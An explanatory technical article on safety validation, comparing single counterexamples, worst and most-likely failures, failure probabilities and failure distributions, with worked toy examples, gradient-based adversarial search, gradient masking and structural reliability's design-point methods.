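# Single counterexamples and failure distributions in the testing of learned and controlled systems

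## What testing for failures looks for

Failure testing means running a system, mostly in simulation, under conditions that its designer does not control, to learn when it breaks a stated requirement. Engineers test autopilots, self-driving cars, robots and power grids this way, and researchers now test neural networks this way too. Many tests are meant to find a single set of conditions that makes the system fail. Others are meant to establish which failures occur, in what proportions and how often. A method can do well on the first aim and badly on the second, and readers easily mistake a result on one for an answer to the other.

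### Two systems, one description

Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in the F-16 fighter, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), and hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot unconscious or disoriented. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up without pilot input. The F-16 has carried such a system since November 2014, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) credits it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019.

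Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated aircraft autopilot in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. The aircraft starts at 600 feet, pitched 30 degrees down and rolled 20 degrees, and the autopilot has to recover using measurements of orientation and angular velocity. They added random noise to six of these measurements at each of 200 time steps, so each run depends on 1,200 random numbers. Over ten million random runs, they estimated a failure probability of about 1.1×10⁻⁴, or roughly one run in 9,000.

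The autopilot is the *system under test*, meaning the controller, policy or model whose failures the tester wants to find. The *disturbance* $x$ is everything the designer does not control in one run. Here it consists of the 1,200 noise values, and in other problems it may include wind or the actions of other drivers. The *disturbance model* $p(x)$ is the probability distribution that the tester assumes for disturbances, and some papers call it the prior. A *simulator* turns a disturbance into a run, which is a record of what the system and its surroundings did.

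The tester uses the run to compute a *robustness value* $\rho(x)$, which measures how far the run was from failure and is zero or negative if the system failed. For ground collision, this could be the lowest height above the terrain during the run. The *failure region* $F$ is the set of all disturbances with $\rho(x) \le 0$, and a *counterexample is* any member of it. Often $F$ has several clusters or separate parts, such as the disturbances that make a pendulum fall to the left and those that make it fall to the right. Each of these is a *failure mode*.

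The tester chooses what goes into $x$, and that choice limits what the test can find. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, also worked on ground-collision avoidance for the F-16, but their disturbance consists of five numbers that describe the aircraft's initial condition. Their search could find a dangerous starting attitude but not a dangerous sequence of sensor errors, because they did not vary sensor error.

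An image classifier fits the same description, although it has no physics and no time steps. Take a neural network that gives each possible class $i$ a score $z_i$ and answers with the highest-scoring class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, start from one image and let every pixel change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The disturbance is the change, and their disturbance model is uniform: all permitted changes are equally likely. One pass through the network takes the place of the simulator. If $c$ is the class that the network gives to the unchanged image, a suitable robustness value is

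$$\rho(x) = z_c - \max_{i \ne c} z_i ,$$

the lead of that class over the runner-up. (Webb and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that failure begins at zero and runs upwards.) When the lead disappears, the small change has altered the answer, and the changed image is what machine-learning researchers call an adversarial example.

### Five questions

**Is there any failure?** The tester wants some $x$ with

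$$\rho(x) \le 0 .$$

*Falsification* is the search for any counterexample to a stated requirement. One counterexample shows that the system can violate the requirement, but showing that it cannot requires a proof that covers every disturbance. Webb and colleagues point out that such proofs do not scale to the networks used in many applications. Random testing cannot replace a proof because it can miss counterexamples. In one of their experiments, a small network with six inputs had to judge whether two cars would collide. Formal verification had established that 172 of 500 requirements on the network could be violated, but testing ten billion random inputs per requirement produced no counterexample for eight of the 172.

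**Which failure is the worst?** Here the tester minimises the robustness value:

$$x_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_x \rho(x) .$$

This does not use the disturbance model, so the answer depends on how the tester measures severity. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of requiring that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals over time, gives a standard way to compute $\rho$. For this requirement, $\rho$ is found by taking the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100) at each moment, and then the smallest of these values over the run.

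Suppose that in run A the aircraft pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically, while in run B one passes directly over the other with 60 feet to spare. Run A scores −50 and run B −40, so A is worse. If each distance is divided by its limit before comparing, run A scores −0.1 and run B −0.4, so B is worse, even though neither run has changed. Corso and colleagues warn more generally that variables with large magnitudes can dominate a robustness value.

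**Which failure is the most likely?** The tester looks for the point of the failure region where the disturbance model has its highest density:

$$x_{\text{likely}} = \arg\max_{x \in F} p(x) .$$

The search for the most likely failure uses only the sign of the robustness value, and its result depends heavily on the assumed $p(x)$. If disturbances follow a normal distribution centred on zero with equal spread in every direction, density falls with distance from zero, so the most likely failure is the smallest disturbance that causes one. For classifiers, this is known as the minimum adversarial distortion. Under a uniform model like the one Webb and colleagues use, all failures have the same density, so no single failure is the most likely.

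**What is the failure probability?** This is the total probability of the failure region:

$$P_F = \int \mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \le 0]\; p(x)\, dx ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Webb and colleagues propose this number as a measure of a network's robustness, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes that, unlike adversarial robustness, it does not require the nearest counterexample. The practical argument for it is that a flawless classifier is rarely on offer. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) makes the case for applications that tolerate some risk, where ruling out every adversarial input is typically neither feasible nor necessary.

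Webb and colleagues note a serious exception. An attacker does not draw inputs from $p(x)$, and if the attacker is effective, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. The failures may even have probability zero under $p(x)$, so that $P_F = 0$ even though someone can make the system fail whenever they choose.

**What is the failure distribution?** This is the disturbance model conditioned on failure:

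$$p(x \mid F) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \le 0]}{P_F} \;\propto\; p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \le 0] .$$

If we ran the system a very large number of times under $p(x)$ and discarded every safe run, the disturbances in the remaining runs would follow the failure distribution. This distribution gives the share of failures that belongs to each failure mode and the variety within each mode.

With the full formula for this distribution, a tester could find the most likely failure, which is at the highest peak, and the failure probability, which equals $p(x)/p(x \mid F)$ at any failing point. In practice, testers get a set of samples instead. A thousand sampled failures might show that nine in ten belong to one mode, but they don't show whether the system fails once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Identifying the worst failure also requires a severity scale, which the distribution doesn't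 provide.

### A two-region example

In two dimensions all five answers are easy to compute. Let the disturbance be a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ whose coordinates are independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails in two places: everywhere in the half-plane $x_1 \ge 3$, and in a small disc of radius 0.05 around the point $(-2, 0)$. For the robustness value take the distance to the nearest failure, counted as negative inside the failure region:

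$$\rho(x) = \min\bigl(3 - x_1,\;\; \lVert x - (-2,0) \rVert - 0.05\bigr) .$$

The probability that a run falls in the half-plane is the probability that a standard normal variable reaches 3, about 1.35×10⁻³. The disc is so small that the density hardly varies across it, so its probability is roughly the density at its centre, $e^{-2}/2\pi \approx 0.0215$, times its area, $\pi \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.00785$, which is about 1.7×10⁻⁴. Together the two regions have a probability of about 1.52×10⁻³, or one run in 660, and the disc accounts for 11% of that.

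The most likely failure is nevertheless in the disc, whose edge comes within 1.95 of the origin, while the half-plane begins at a distance of 3. The density at $(-1.95, 0)$ is about 13 times that at $(3, 0)$, but the half-plane's larger area makes up for its lower density.

| Question | Answer in the two-region example |
|---|---|
| Any failure? | Yes; $(3.5, 1)$ is one |
| The worst | None without a limit on disturbances; within distance 5 of the origin, $(5, 0)$, with $\rho = -2$ |
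| The most likely | $(-1.95, 0)$, on the edge of the disc |
| Failure probability | About 1.52×10⁻³ |
| Failure distribution | 89% in the half-plane, mostly just beyond $x_1 = 3$ and spread widely in $x_2$; 11% in the disc, almost evenly spread |

Suppose an engineer knows only the most likely failure and makes a *repair*, a change to the system's parameters after which the failures found no longer occur. Even if the repair removes every failure in the disc and causes none elsewhere, the failure probability falls only from 1.52×10⁻³ to 1.35×10⁻³, which leaves eight out of nine failures in place.

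The worst failure lies in the larger region only by luck. Its density is about 40,000 times lower than that of the most likely failure, so it is hardly typical of what goes wrong in use. The tester could just as well have weighted depth inside the disc a hundred times more heavily, perhaps because failures there destroy the aircraft and failures in the half-plane only damage it. The worst failure would then be at the centre of the disc, but the failure region, the failure probability and the failure distribution would not change.

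The failure probability also does not show where failures occur. A system that fails only when $x_1 \ge 2.96$ has nearly the same $P_F$ but one failure mode instead of two.

This example depends on the two regions being unequal. Delecki and colleagues include a similar toy problem among their tests, with normally distributed disturbances in the plane and failures in two distant corners, but those corners are mirror images. Each contains half of the failures, and their most likely points are equally likely. A search that returned only one corner would miss half of the failures, but the missed half would be no more important than the half it found.

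### Where the questions come from

The first two questions come from work that tries to make systems fail. Control engineers wrote requirements in temporal logic and used an optimiser to push the robustness value below zero, and machine-learning researchers began in the 2010s to look for small image changes that flip a classifier's answer. Questions about probability come from older work in structural reliability, where engineers estimate how likely a part is to fail (for example, Tuegel (2020) on fatigue in aircraft, in *Aircraft Structural Reliability and Risk Analysis Handbook*), and in the simulation of rare events. The method that Webb and colleagues apply to neural networks goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission.

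The survey by Corso and colleagues covers much of this work and names three tasks: falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation. It treats minimising a robustness value mainly as a way to find counterexamples. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer and co-authors, which MIT Press has scheduled for November 2026, divides the subject similarly. According to the Penguin Random House description, it covers falsification and failure probability estimation first, then formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach. A Stanford course on validation also separates the tasks. Students find the most likely failure of three systems in *Project 1* and estimate the failure probability in *Project 2*. Kochenderfer co-wrote both the survey and the textbook and works at Stanford, so this agreement is weaker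 evidence of a settled standard than it would be from independent sources.

The survey discusses the failure distribution under *importance sampling*, not in its list of tasks. Importance sampling means sampling where failures are common and then reweighting each sample to recover its true probability. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal distribution to sample from is $p(x \mid F)$, which would give an estimate of $P_F$ with no random error. Nobody can use it directly, because its formula contains the unknown $P_F$.

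Other work treats the failure distribution as a goal in its own right. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) aims to estimate it for driving. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, call estimating it a key step in validation, because engineers need to know what the failure modes are and how likely each one is to decide which deserve more work. They object that falsification methods tend to converge to a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one. When a search or generator returns only one or a few of the failure modes, this is called *mode collapse*. Dawson and Fan raise the same objection to *local search*, which improves one candidate by small steps, usually along a gradient. They say it typically yields a single counterexample, when the designer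 would rather know the range of ways in which the system can fail.

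## Why a gradient search ends at one failure

Dawson and Fan object that local search returns only one answer, but they use gradients in their own method because gradients make a search fast. A gradient search is fast and returns only one answer because each step uses only information from a single run about disturbances close to the one tested. A step therefore takes little computation even when the disturbance has a thousand components, but failures further away don't affect where the search goes.

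### The algorithm

The standard version is *projected gradient descent*. The tester fixes an allowed set $S$ of disturbances, such as all winds below a certain speed, and a step size $\alpha$. The search then goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting disturbance $x_0$ in $S$, often zero or a random point.
2. Run the simulator with the current disturbance $x_k$ and compute $\rho(x_k)$. If it is zero or below, $x_k$ is a counterexample and the search can stop.
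3. Compute the gradient $\nabla\rho(x_k)$, which gives the rate at which the robustness value changes with each component of the disturbance.
4. Take a small step against the gradient, which lowers the robustness value.
5. If the step has left $S$, project: move to the nearest point inside $S$.
6. Go back to step 2.

Steps 4 and 5 together are

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_S\bigl(x_k - \alpha\,\nabla\rho(x_k)\bigr),$$

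where $\Pi_S$ is the projection. A tester who wants the worst failure ignores the stopping rule and continues until the robustness value no longer falls.

For image classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a variant that climbs instead of descending. It raises the network's loss $L$, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability:

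$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_S\bigl(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\bigr).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each component, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. Projection then cuts any pixel change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$.

Step 3 takes more work for a controller, because a disturbance early in the run affects everything that follows. A gust moves the aircraft, the sensors register the movement, the autopilot reacts, and the reaction changes the next state. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, write out the derivative for such a loop. Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$, $o_t = R(s_t)$ what the sensors or cameras return, $u_t = \pi(o_t)$ the controller's action, and $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, x)$ the next state. If the disturbance acts through the dynamics $f$, the chain rule gives

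$$\frac{d\rho}{dx} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{ds_t}{dx}, \qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_t}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_t}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t}\right)\frac{ds_t}{dx}.$$

The term $\partial f/\partial x$ is the direct push of the disturbance at that moment. The bracket carries the effect of earlier pushes forward, partly through the physics and partly through the controller's reaction. (Sensor noise would add a term inside the controller's part.)

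Programmers write the simulator, the controller and the robustness value in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, which computes these terms automatically by applying the chain rule from the last operation back to the first. This is *backpropagation*, the same procedure used to train neural networks, and a simulator that supports it is called a *differentiable simulator*. Few are available for whole systems. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own simulator and renderer because they couldn't backpropagate through CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

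### Why a step is cheap

One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every component. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe the computation needed for a neural network's gradient as comparable to that needed for the loss. Dawson and Fan report that computing gradients typically doubles or triples a simulator's running time.

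In one task that Dawson and colleagues timed, ten simulated drones must fly to a goal while staying within radio range of one another in an uncertain wind, which 1,280 numbers describe. A run took 0.63 seconds on average without the gradient and 0.71 seconds with it. Without backpropagation, a tester could estimate the same gradient by changing one wind value at a time, but a single step would take 1,281 runs, or more than 13 minutes. For systems that a tester can only query, some estimates need fewer queries. Zarzecki and Arabas cite an attack that perturbs many pixels at once in random patterns and needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than changing one pixel at a time. Backpropagation still needs only one run per step, although it uses a lot of memory because it has to keep that run's intermediate values.

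High dimension helps the attacker. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. Suppose that the loss is roughly linear near the image and equally sensitive to each number, with slope $g$. Changing every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the loss by $3072\,\epsilon g$. If each number moves up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel and the loss typically changes by only $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon g$, or about $55\,\epsilon g$. The gradient step changes the loss about 55 times as much as a random step of the same size, and this factor grows with the number of dimensions. Random noise that looks just as faint therefore usually leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

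### Basins in the two-region example

In the two-region example, the system fails in a large half-plane, $x_1 \ge 3$, and in a small disc around $(-2, 0)$. Minimising the robustness value there is the same as maximising the larger of two numbers:

$$-\rho(x) = \max\bigl(x_1 - 3,\;\; 0.05 - \lVert x - (-2,0) \rVert\bigr).$$

Only the larger number affects the gradient. At the origin the numbers are −3 for the half-plane and −1.95 for the disc, so the search moves left, toward the disc. With steps of length 0.1, it reaches the disc at the twentieth step. The half-plane, which holds 89% of the failures, never affects the search.

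The set of starting points from which a search ends in the same place is a *basin of attraction*. The two basins meet where the two numbers are equal, which means where the distance to the disc's centre is $3.05 - x_1$. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives a parabola:

$$x_1 = 0.525 - 0.099\,x_2^2 .$$

Searches that start to the left of this curve go to the disc, those that start to the right go to the half-plane, and none cross the curve.

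The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points. If these points are drawn from the disturbance model, 66% of them lie in the disc's basin and 34% in the half-plane's, so ten restarts have a 98% probability of finding both failure modes. But the disc holds only 11% of the failures. An engineer who read the restart counts as shares of failures would conclude that the disc failure is about twice as common as the half-plane failure, when the half-plane failure is about eight times as common. The counts measure the probability of starting in each basin, and a basin consists almost entirely of disturbances that cause no failure.

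Like the worst failure, the basins depend on how the tester scales the robustness value. If the tester halves the half-plane's term, from $3 - x_1$ to $(3 - x_1)/2$, the system still fails in the same places. But the search from the origin now ends in the half-plane, and the share of restarts that end in the disc drops from 66% to about 31%.

Restarts can also lose the variety within a mode. If the tester limits disturbances to a distance of 5 from the origin and lets each search continue to its minimum, every search in the half-plane ends at the point $(5, 0)$, and every search in the disc ends at the disc's centre. A thousand restarts then return only two distinct disturbances, one of them about 660 times. Stopping each search at its first failure preserves more variety, but the failures found are still in the wrong proportions.

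### Getting stuck and aiming at a point

A gradient search can have two separate faults, which people often conflate when they criticize it for being "local" rather than "global". It may be unable to leave the basin where it started. It may also be designed to find a single point, so that it returns one failure even when it works perfectly.

A global optimizer solves only the first problem. In the two-region example, a perfect one would return $(5, 0)$ every time, and the tester would never find the disc. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead, which may change the point returned but still gives only one.

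A method can also sample one failure region correctly and still miss another. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) samples by a random walk whose long-run visits follow a chosen distribution, here the failure distribution. If the walk starts in the half-plane and takes small steps, it can't cross the nearly five units of safe ground to the disc. Its samples will correctly represent the failures in the half-plane but include none from the disc. Dawson and Fan warn more generally that MCMC moves slowly between well-separated modes.

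| | Target: a single point | Target: the failure distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Can get stuck** | Projected gradient descent | One MCMC chain with small steps |
| **Searches the whole space** | An evolutionary algorithm | Random runs from $p(x)$, keeping only the failures |

The bottom row shows what the methods do with enough computing time. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidates, combines and mutates them, and keeps the better ones, but it may still miss a narrow basin. Random runs give exact samples of the failure distribution but are far too slow when failures are rare.

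Zarzecki and Arabas tried to show that attacks on image classifiers need global methods. They wrote a simple local search that raises the values of randomly chosen pixels until the classifier errs, then reduces each change in turn as far as possible without restoring the right answer. They ran it with up to 1,000 random seeds per image and got different perturbations of varying quality. They concluded from this that the problem has many local optima, and then compared seven global optimizers, including several evolutionary algorithms.

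Their conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The second phase never raises one pixel to lower another, so even a linear classifier, which has a single smallest perturbation, would give a different result for each seed, depending on which pixels the first phase selected. The optimizers they compared also search for one best perturbation for each image, so they belong in the bottom left of the table. A better result there would not show how failures are distributed.

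A search that uses no gradients can still be local. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tested two driving planners that they could run but not differentiate. They introduced errors into the information the planner received about nearby vehicles, including missed vehicles, wrong positions and wrong orientations. They first hid one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If a collision followed, they shortened the time the vehicle was hidden as far as they could while keeping the collision. Then they made small random changes to the errors and kept a change only if it improved the score for perception quality and the run still broke a driving rule. The method found failures in urban and highway scenarios even though standard metrics rated the perception highly. They also found that these failures were isolated in the planner's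 input space. An isolated failure is a valid counterexample, but it may be very improbable.

### When the gradient misleads

Everything so far assumes that the gradient points towards failure. In physical systems this assumption breaks in several ways.

- **Contact.** While a robot's hand is a centimetre away from a cup, a small change in the hand's path has no effect on the cup, and the gradient is zero. Once they touch, a small change can decide whether the cup falls. Dawson and colleagues prove that their gradient-based sampler converges quickly if the cost varies smoothly, and they note that rigid contact violates this condition. Many contact simulators also solve an equation at every time step, and backpropagating through the solver's iterations usually gives poor gradients.
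- **Occlusion.** When one car hides another from a camera, a slight movement can make the hidden car's pixels appear all at once. The derivative of the image then misses the jump or becomes erratic.
- **Saturation.** If a rudder is already at its limit, a slightly stronger command does nothing. The controller's part of the chain rule becomes zero, although a larger change in the disturbance could bring the rudder back from its limit and alter the run.

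Occlusion may have affected the results of the *RADIUM* experiments. One baseline alternated between gradient search for failures and gradient-based repair. The gradient-based methods achieved lower failure rates than the gradient-free ones in tasks without cameras, but this baseline lost its advantage over a black-box method when the tasks included cameras. Dawson and colleagues suggest poor gradients from the renderer as a possible reason.

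An image classifier can have adversarial examples but no gradient useful for finding them, a problem called *gradient masking*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They describe three causes. Some defences include an operation that has no derivative or an incorrect one. Others transform the image at random, so the gradient from one random draw is misleading. Others run the image through so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

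Each case has a workaround. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function $g$ that changes it only slightly, then classifies the result. If $g$ has no derivative, the attacker can run $g$ as usual in the forward pass and use a derivative of 1 in the backward pass, as if $g$ had left the image unchanged. The attacker can handle random transformations by averaging the gradient over many draws, and long chains of computation by using a change of variables that avoids the unusable gradient. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six defences, each tested separately, to between 0 and 9%, while a seventh kept 55%.

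For a tester, the lesson is that a search that finds nothing may have failed as a search. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs:

- a single large step succeeds more often than many small ones;
- attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them;
- random sampling finds counterexamples that the gradient search missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate;
- some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

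None of these should happen if the gradient is useful, but their absence doesn't prove that it is. Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case.

### Gradient attacks since 2025

Masking doesn't require a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks failed on three convolutional networks for numerical reasons, even with unlimited changes to the image. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. When the correct class leads by a score of 20, that probability is about 2×10⁻⁹. A search that uses only the gradient's sign can work with a tiny gradient, but rounding can turn it into exactly zero, which stops the search. Mahmood and colleagues solved the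 problem with a loss based on the difference between the class scores, which doesn't flatten out in this way. The robustness value given earlier for classifiers, the lead of one class over the runner-up, has the same advantage.

Rounding affects standard benchmarks too. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites extensive evidence that gradient attacks make networks look more robust than they are and discusses floating-point error as one cause.

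The older faults also recur in newer defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites findings that common tools compute wrong gradients for defences that clean an image before classification with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image. Against one of them, the attack did about as well when random noise replaced the gradient, so the gradient carried little information about where the failures are. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

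A sound attack can perform poorly because of how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 102 attacks against nine networks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful changes found by any attack in the benchmark, with 100% as the best score. One well-known variant of projected gradient descent scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They trace gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Smaller successful changes may exist even when an attack scores 100%, because the scores are relative to the best results in the benchmark, not the true optimum.

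Given these results, a search that finds no failure is weaker evidence that none exists. A counterexample that a search does find is still valid, because the tester can confirm it by running the system again.

### What similar losses show

The best evidence in favour of local search comes from Mądry and colleagues. For each image they took from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10, they started projected gradient search at 100,000 random points within the permitted changes and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for an image were close together, with no outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attack. If almost every local maximum is about as bad as every other, it matters little that a search gets stuck in one.

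Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that other attacks using only gradients wouldn't find much higher losses, so a network that withstands projected gradient search should withstand them too. They trained networks on the attacks the search produced, and the best CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under their strongest attacks. Athalye and colleagues included this defence among the nine they examined, found no sign of masked gradients, and measured a similar accuracy, 47%. Local search with restarts takes little compute and has a good record of finding how high the loss can go on image classifiers.

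Mądry and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, but that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. Restarts matter more than tight clustering might suggest. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that they help most attacks, especially against networks trained for robustness. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the success rate of attacks on more modern vision networks but didn't change the networks' ranking.

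A tester also can't judge how robust a network is from the way its loss changes during an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared small networks trained on pictures of clothing to resist attacks of different strengths. Their average loss rose in similar ways during an attack, although some resisted far more attacks than others. This is minor evidence, from one author and one small architecture.

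The more important limit is that searches reaching equal loss can still find different failures. Mądry and colleagues also compared the positions of the maxima and found them about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, with angles close to 90 degrees between the perturbations. Two random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the perturbations had about as much in common as two random patterns.

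The maxima are not necessarily separate failure modes. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. If it stays high enough that the classifier misclassifies every point on the line, both maxima belong to one connected part of the failure region. Loss values, distances and angles also don't show whether two perturbations cause the same kind of mistake, such as turning a 4 into a 9. Since the starting points were uniform over the permitted changes, the number of searches that reach a given area again reflects the size of its basin.

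There is also little reason to expect searches outside image classification to end at similar losses. In the two-region example, they end at robustness values of −0.05 and −2. The values for an aircraft that scrapes a ridge and one that dives into the ground would differ in the same way. A tester who kept only the run with the lowest value would discard the other failure mode.

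## The worst, the most likely and the typical failure

Searching for the most likely failure doesn't require a severity scale, which is needed to define the worst failure. When there are many disturbances, the most likely failure can be unlike nearly every failure that engineers see in use, although its name suggests otherwise.

### One hundred disturbances

Let the disturbance consist of 100 independent standard normal values, and let the system fail when the first value is at least 3. The failure probability is about 1.35×10⁻³, as for the half-plane in the two-region example. The density of the disturbance model is

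$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-50}\, e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2},$$

which depends only on the length $\lVert x \rVert$ of the disturbance. The most likely failure is therefore the shortest one, $(3, 0, \dots, 0)$, with length 3.

When the system fails in use, the other 99 values are as random as ever, because they play no part in the failure. Each adds 1 to the squared length on average, which makes 99. The first value averages

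$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_1 \ge 3] = \frac{\varphi(3)}{\Phi(-3)} \approx 3.28,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Its square averages $1 + 3 \times 3.28$, or about 10.85. The squared length of a failure is thus about 110 on average, and a typical failure has a length of about 10.5. Fewer than one failure in 10²¹ has a length of 5 or less.

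The density at the most likely failure is about 8×10²¹ times the density at a typical one, but there is very little volume at its distance from the origin. The volume at distance $r$ grows like $r^{99}$, while the density falls like $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product is largest at $r = \sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$, and almost all runs lie in a thin shell near that distance, whether they fail or not. With 1,200 values, as in the autopilot test, the shell would be at a distance of about 35.

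The worst failure exists only if the tester limits the disturbance. A limit of 12 on the length would include 99.7% of all runs.

| | First value | Other 99 values | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical safe run | Between −1 and 1, most often | Random, each about 1 in size | About 10 |
| Typical failure | About 3.3 | Random, each about 1 in size | About 10.5 |
| Most likely failure | 3 | All zero | 3 |
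| Worst failure within length 12 | 12 | All zero | 12 |

An engineer who replays the most likely failure sees one large error in an otherwise noise-free run. Real failures have a similar error along with ordinary noise. This difference does little harm here, because the engineer still learns the right cause.

The most likely failure can also suggest the wrong cause for most failures. Suppose the system also fails when the noise vector has length 11.84 or more, perhaps because the controller overheats a motor by reacting to the noise. About 0.5% of runs are that noisy. The most likely failure is still $(3, 0, \dots, 0)$, but nearly four in five failures now come from the overall strength of the noise alone, and a repair aimed at the most likely failure would not prevent any of them.

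### The design point

Structural engineers have built methods on the most likely failure since the 1970s. They first transform the uncertain loads and strengths of a structure into independent standard normal variables. They call the failing point nearest to the origin the *design point* and its distance $\beta$ the *reliability index*. Chiron (2023), in a thesis on rare failures in high dimensions, explains how the *first-order reliability method* turns this distance into a probability:

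1. Search for the shortest disturbance that causes failure, usually with gradients.
2. Replace the boundary of the failure region by the flat surface that touches it at that point.
3. Compute the probability of everything beyond the flat surface. Rotating a standard normal distribution does not change it, so the engineer can turn the axes until the design point lies on the first one. The region beyond the surface is then $x_1 \ge \beta$, which gives

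$$P_F \approx \Phi(-\beta).$$

In the example with 100 disturbances and failure at $x_1 \ge 3$, the boundary is flat, so a point that resembles almost no actual failure still gives the exact failure probability. Chiron notes that, when a gradient is available, the method can estimate very small probabilities from fewer than a hundred evaluations.

If the boundary is not flat, the estimate can be far off even in two dimensions. In the two-region example, the design point is on the edge of the small disc, at a distance of 1.95. The method replaces the disc with a half-plane, which gives an estimate of $\Phi(-1.95)$, or about 2.6%. The true failure probability is 0.15%, so the estimate is 17 times too high.

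With many disturbances, a bend too slight to notice has a similar effect. Let the system fail when

$$x_1 \ge 3 + 0.005\,(x_2^2 + \dots + x_{100}^2).$$

Moving three units along any one of the other axes raises the threshold by only 0.045. But in a typical run the sum in the bracket is about 99, which raises the threshold to almost 3.5 and lowers the failure probability to 2.5×10⁻⁴. If the plus sign becomes a minus sign, the boundary bends towards the origin and the failure probability rises to 6.2×10⁻³. The design point and the first-order estimate of 1.35×10⁻³ are the same in both cases.

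A second-order method corrects for the curvatures $\kappa_i$ of the boundary at the design point:

$$P_F \approx \Phi(-\beta)\prod_{i=1}^{99} \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\kappa_i}} .$$

Every curvature here is 0.01 or −0.01, and the formula gives 3.1×10⁻⁴ and 6.1×10⁻³, which are much closer. To use it, the engineer needs second derivatives, and there are 5,050 of them for 100 disturbances. The correction also uses only the shape of the boundary at the design point, and most runs are about ten units from that point.

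Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used this geometry to challenge the significance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems. Chiron explains their argument that design points usually lie outside the thin shell where the runs are, so their surroundings have negligible probability, and an approximation that fits the boundary near them may be wrong inside the shell. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) makes the same point in terms of volume, attributing most of the failure probability in high dimensions to regions with low density and large volume. Katafygiotis and Zuev also concluded that it is practically impossible to select a suitable fixed distribution for importance sampling in general nonlinear problems of this kind.

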